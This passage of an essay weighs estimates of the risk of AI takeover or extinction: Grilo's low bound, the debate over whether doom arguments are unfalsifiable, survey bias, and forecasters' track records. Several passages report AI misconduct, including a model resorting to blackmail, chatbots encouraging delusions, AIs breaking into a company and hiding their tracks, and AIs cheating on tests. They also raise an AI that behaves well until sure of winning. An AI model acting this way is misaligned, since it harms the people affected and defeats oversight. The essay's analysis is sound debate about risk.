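Grilo replies to Katz that an event can be very unlikely even if its probability might be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, but he leaves out the chance that the range itself is wrong. If every tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true risk, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the true risk is 1%, far above the range, would add 0.001 percentage points, which is 20 million times that mean and as much as his bound allows in total.

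Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument leaves much less room for error. Grilo could therefore defend his bound better by arguing that AIs will specialise and, separately, that rivals will keep pace with any leader. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. Even a 5% risk of takeover in that case would add only 0.0005 percentage points to the total risk, which is within his bound.

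The two claims would probably fail together, because an intelligence explosion could produce an AI that is better at everything and also leave its rivals behind. Confidence of 99% in either claim also seems too high, given how strongly AI abilities rise together. Giving each claim a 10% chance of being wrong raises the estimate to 0.05%, even if the errors are independent. That is 50 times Grilo's bound, but single-agent takeover would still be very unlikely.

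### Does this inflate every far-fetched risk?

Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world and that not dropping it is just as likely to bring disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so the figure is a poor estimate of the overall probability. The possibility of error doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because the error would have to be one that allows a disaster, and someone would still have to estimate how likely the disaster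 would then be.

The total depends almost entirely on that second estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, replacing the 5% with one in a million would have left the total at one in a million. The argument from error is therefore good for showing that a tiny number is overconfident, but not for finding the right number. Many researchers take seriously a mechanism by which AI could take power, which justifies putting the risk well above the risk from a pencil, though not at 5% in particular.

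A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets their way by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply works against someone who accepts those probabilities, but not against Grilo, who thinks they are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

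### Numbers that nobody can check

Most of the high estimates have the opposite problem: there is no published calculation in which to look for a mistake. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasts of rain draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Averaging the experts doesn't help, in her view, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. (She also turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which shows how easily these figures lose their terms.)

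If that is right, it applies equally to the low estimates. Grilo calls his bound a guess, and he also has no record of successful or failed AI takeovers to base it on. Rejecting every estimate wouldn't show that the risk is negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to use rough judgements when they have nothing better.

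Tim Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

Surviving the coming decade would also be weak evidence about which estimate was right. Someone might think that 10% and 0.001% are equally likely to be the right estimate of the risk of extinction in that decade. After ten safe years, that person should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of having been right, because survival was likely under both estimates. If the risk stayed the same from decade to decade, the odds would reach 100 to one in favour of the lower estimate only after more than 400 years without extinction.

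Harford sees some hope in forecasts of smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. People can observe losses of that size and may learn something from them about larger ones, though not much about an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal for better forecasting tournaments, concedes that long-range debates tend to stall "because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

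Betting doesn't solve the problem either, although Grilo has offered to bet up to $10,000. In the comments under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a user called nonn pointed out to him that money won after AI had transformed or ended the world would be useless. Grilo would therefore pay $1,000 upfront and get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks, at the end of 2034. He guessed that there was a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI. He would then come out ahead on average if the chance of AI making repayment impossible or worthless was below one in three. His willingness to bet suggests that he is sincere, but someone who put that chance at 20% could take the same bet.

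Even an accurate p(doom) might be of limited use. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether that demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about one AI outgrowing the rest or about many AIs that nobody can control, which require different precautions.

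### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, think the highest estimates have a worse fault. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The theory is that current training methods will produce AIs with goals quite alien to ours, which will kill everyone once they are strong enough. Barnett and his co-authors want predictions about AIs that exist now, and say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first.

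Barnett and his co-authors complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as uninformative because companies train their AIs to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares do count misbehaviour as support for their view, citing a model that resorted to blackmail, antisemitic outbursts from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these failings are all recognisably human and rare.

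S.K., who went through the essay line by line on LessWrong, offers a counterexample that is harder to call human, the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. But the dispute over "alien" matters less than either side suggests. As Katz pointed out, a human who became superintelligent could be dangerous too, and wanting to rule everyone else is a very human goal.

In the more important reply, S.K. argues that the theory doesn't predict takeover attempts now, because no existing AI could succeed and so none would gain anything by trying. Another commenter adds that arguments from logic still count. Some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, and when researchers produce them in the laboratory, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial.

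These replies work as a defence. If a dangerous AI and a safe one would both behave well today, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. But for the same reason, it can't be evidence of danger. When two theories predict the same observations, those observations give no one a reason to change their estimate, whether it is 5% or 95%. A figure of 95% therefore needs strong support from somewhere else, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on theory and analogy. The charge seriously weakens the case for that level of confidence, but it has little force against someone at 5%, who never claimed to know the outcome.

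The argument made by Barnett and his co-authors is also hard to test. They expect developers to make AI safe by trial and error, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They think AIs should pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and people can still notice problems and fix them. But people who fear a sudden loss of control also expect fixes to work until control is lost, so successful fixes don't show which side is right. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 didn't settle the question either. Those who fear a loss of control can cite AIs breaking into a company and hiding their tracks, while Barnett and his co-authors can cite AIs cheating on a test, one of the ordinary faults they had called the most plausible risk.

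The record supports the critics on one point. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. Missing developments like these is a good reason to trust their next confident prediction less.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks. If a fifth of researchers were very worried, and 30% of them replied compared with 15% of the others, the very worried would make up a third of respondents. Nobody knows whether the real difference is that large, but it could be, because more than four in five researchers didn't reply.

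Organisers also choose who takes part. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts ended up near 3%. They may have reached that figure without being influenced by the list, but it's hard to be sure.

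The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Experts' answers probably vary less with wording. Still, a person who has never had to tell 1% from 0.001% in daily life may not have a settled opinion.

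Forecasters' motives may also affect their predictions. Shendruk thinks that someone usually benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction, because the warning draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and from who profits by it. Harford tells of an astrologer who used a prediction to save his own life. Louis XI of France planned to execute him, but spared him after he predicted that he would die three days before the king.

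Interests in this debate could push estimates up or down, though. A warning from Anthropic may make its products sound powerful, but it also encourages governments to restrict them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company and open their essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have good reason to hope the critics are wrong. Safety researchers need funders to believe the danger is real, but many of them chose the job because they were already worried. We can't correct anyone's estimate for these motives, so it is better to give less weight to bare figures and more to arguments that someone with the opposite interest could check.

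### Track records

Some of the shorter-range questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
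| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances lay behind all four results, so this looks more like one big mistake about the speed of AI than four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

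Over all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. General optimism about technology would have made a forecaster more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. On average, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

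The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of many forecasts considerably improved accuracy. This partly answers Shendruk, because averaging can cancel out individual errors even when each forecast is rough. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone had erred in the same direction on AI.

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics,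 such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

Todd had made the same kind of mistake. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He blames this partly on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a later rise from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is equal to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

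Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, although it missed by 20 points on a test of computer hacking. Some of the people most worried about AI expected faster progress than occurred, though they still came closer than most forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

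According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but AI progress seems to be an "anomaly" that top human and AI forecasters both underestimate every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. About a year earlier, AI models had also done significantly worse on conditional ("if") questions than on ordinary ones. This is a reason to be cautious about any AI's estimate of what would happen if capabilities jumped.

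### Faster progress and greater danger

A forecaster who misjudged how fast AI would progress may still be right about the danger. The risk depends on how likely very capable AI is and how likely it is to cause a disaster once it exists, and the resolved questions test only forecasts of the first probability. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks.

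The 2026 expert panel's median estimates for a global catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which gives an idea of how much the first part matters. Someone who accepted both and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the total at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 80% would more than double the total, to 8.4%, but even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. The 2022 superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, but only to about 1%.

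Estimates that rely on slow progress are weakened most. They include fergusq's argument that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given decade and, to a lesser extent, the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction. The 2023 sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly also looks weaker for AI now. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is hardly affected because it does not depend on slow progress.

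One successful forecast supports the sceptics. Todd notes that he and most others expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and it hasn't had one. AI's abilities have so far grown much faster than its economic effects, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected when they distinguished capability from power.

Grilo's bound can hold even if AI advances quickly, but only if rivals keep up, and the same four-month gap is a bigger lead when capability doubles faster. People who were surprised by the pace should therefore be somewhat less sure that no AI can pull far ahead of its rivals. They can't tell from these track records how much less sure to be, because every resolved AI question measured AI against a test or a date rather than the leading AI against its rivals.
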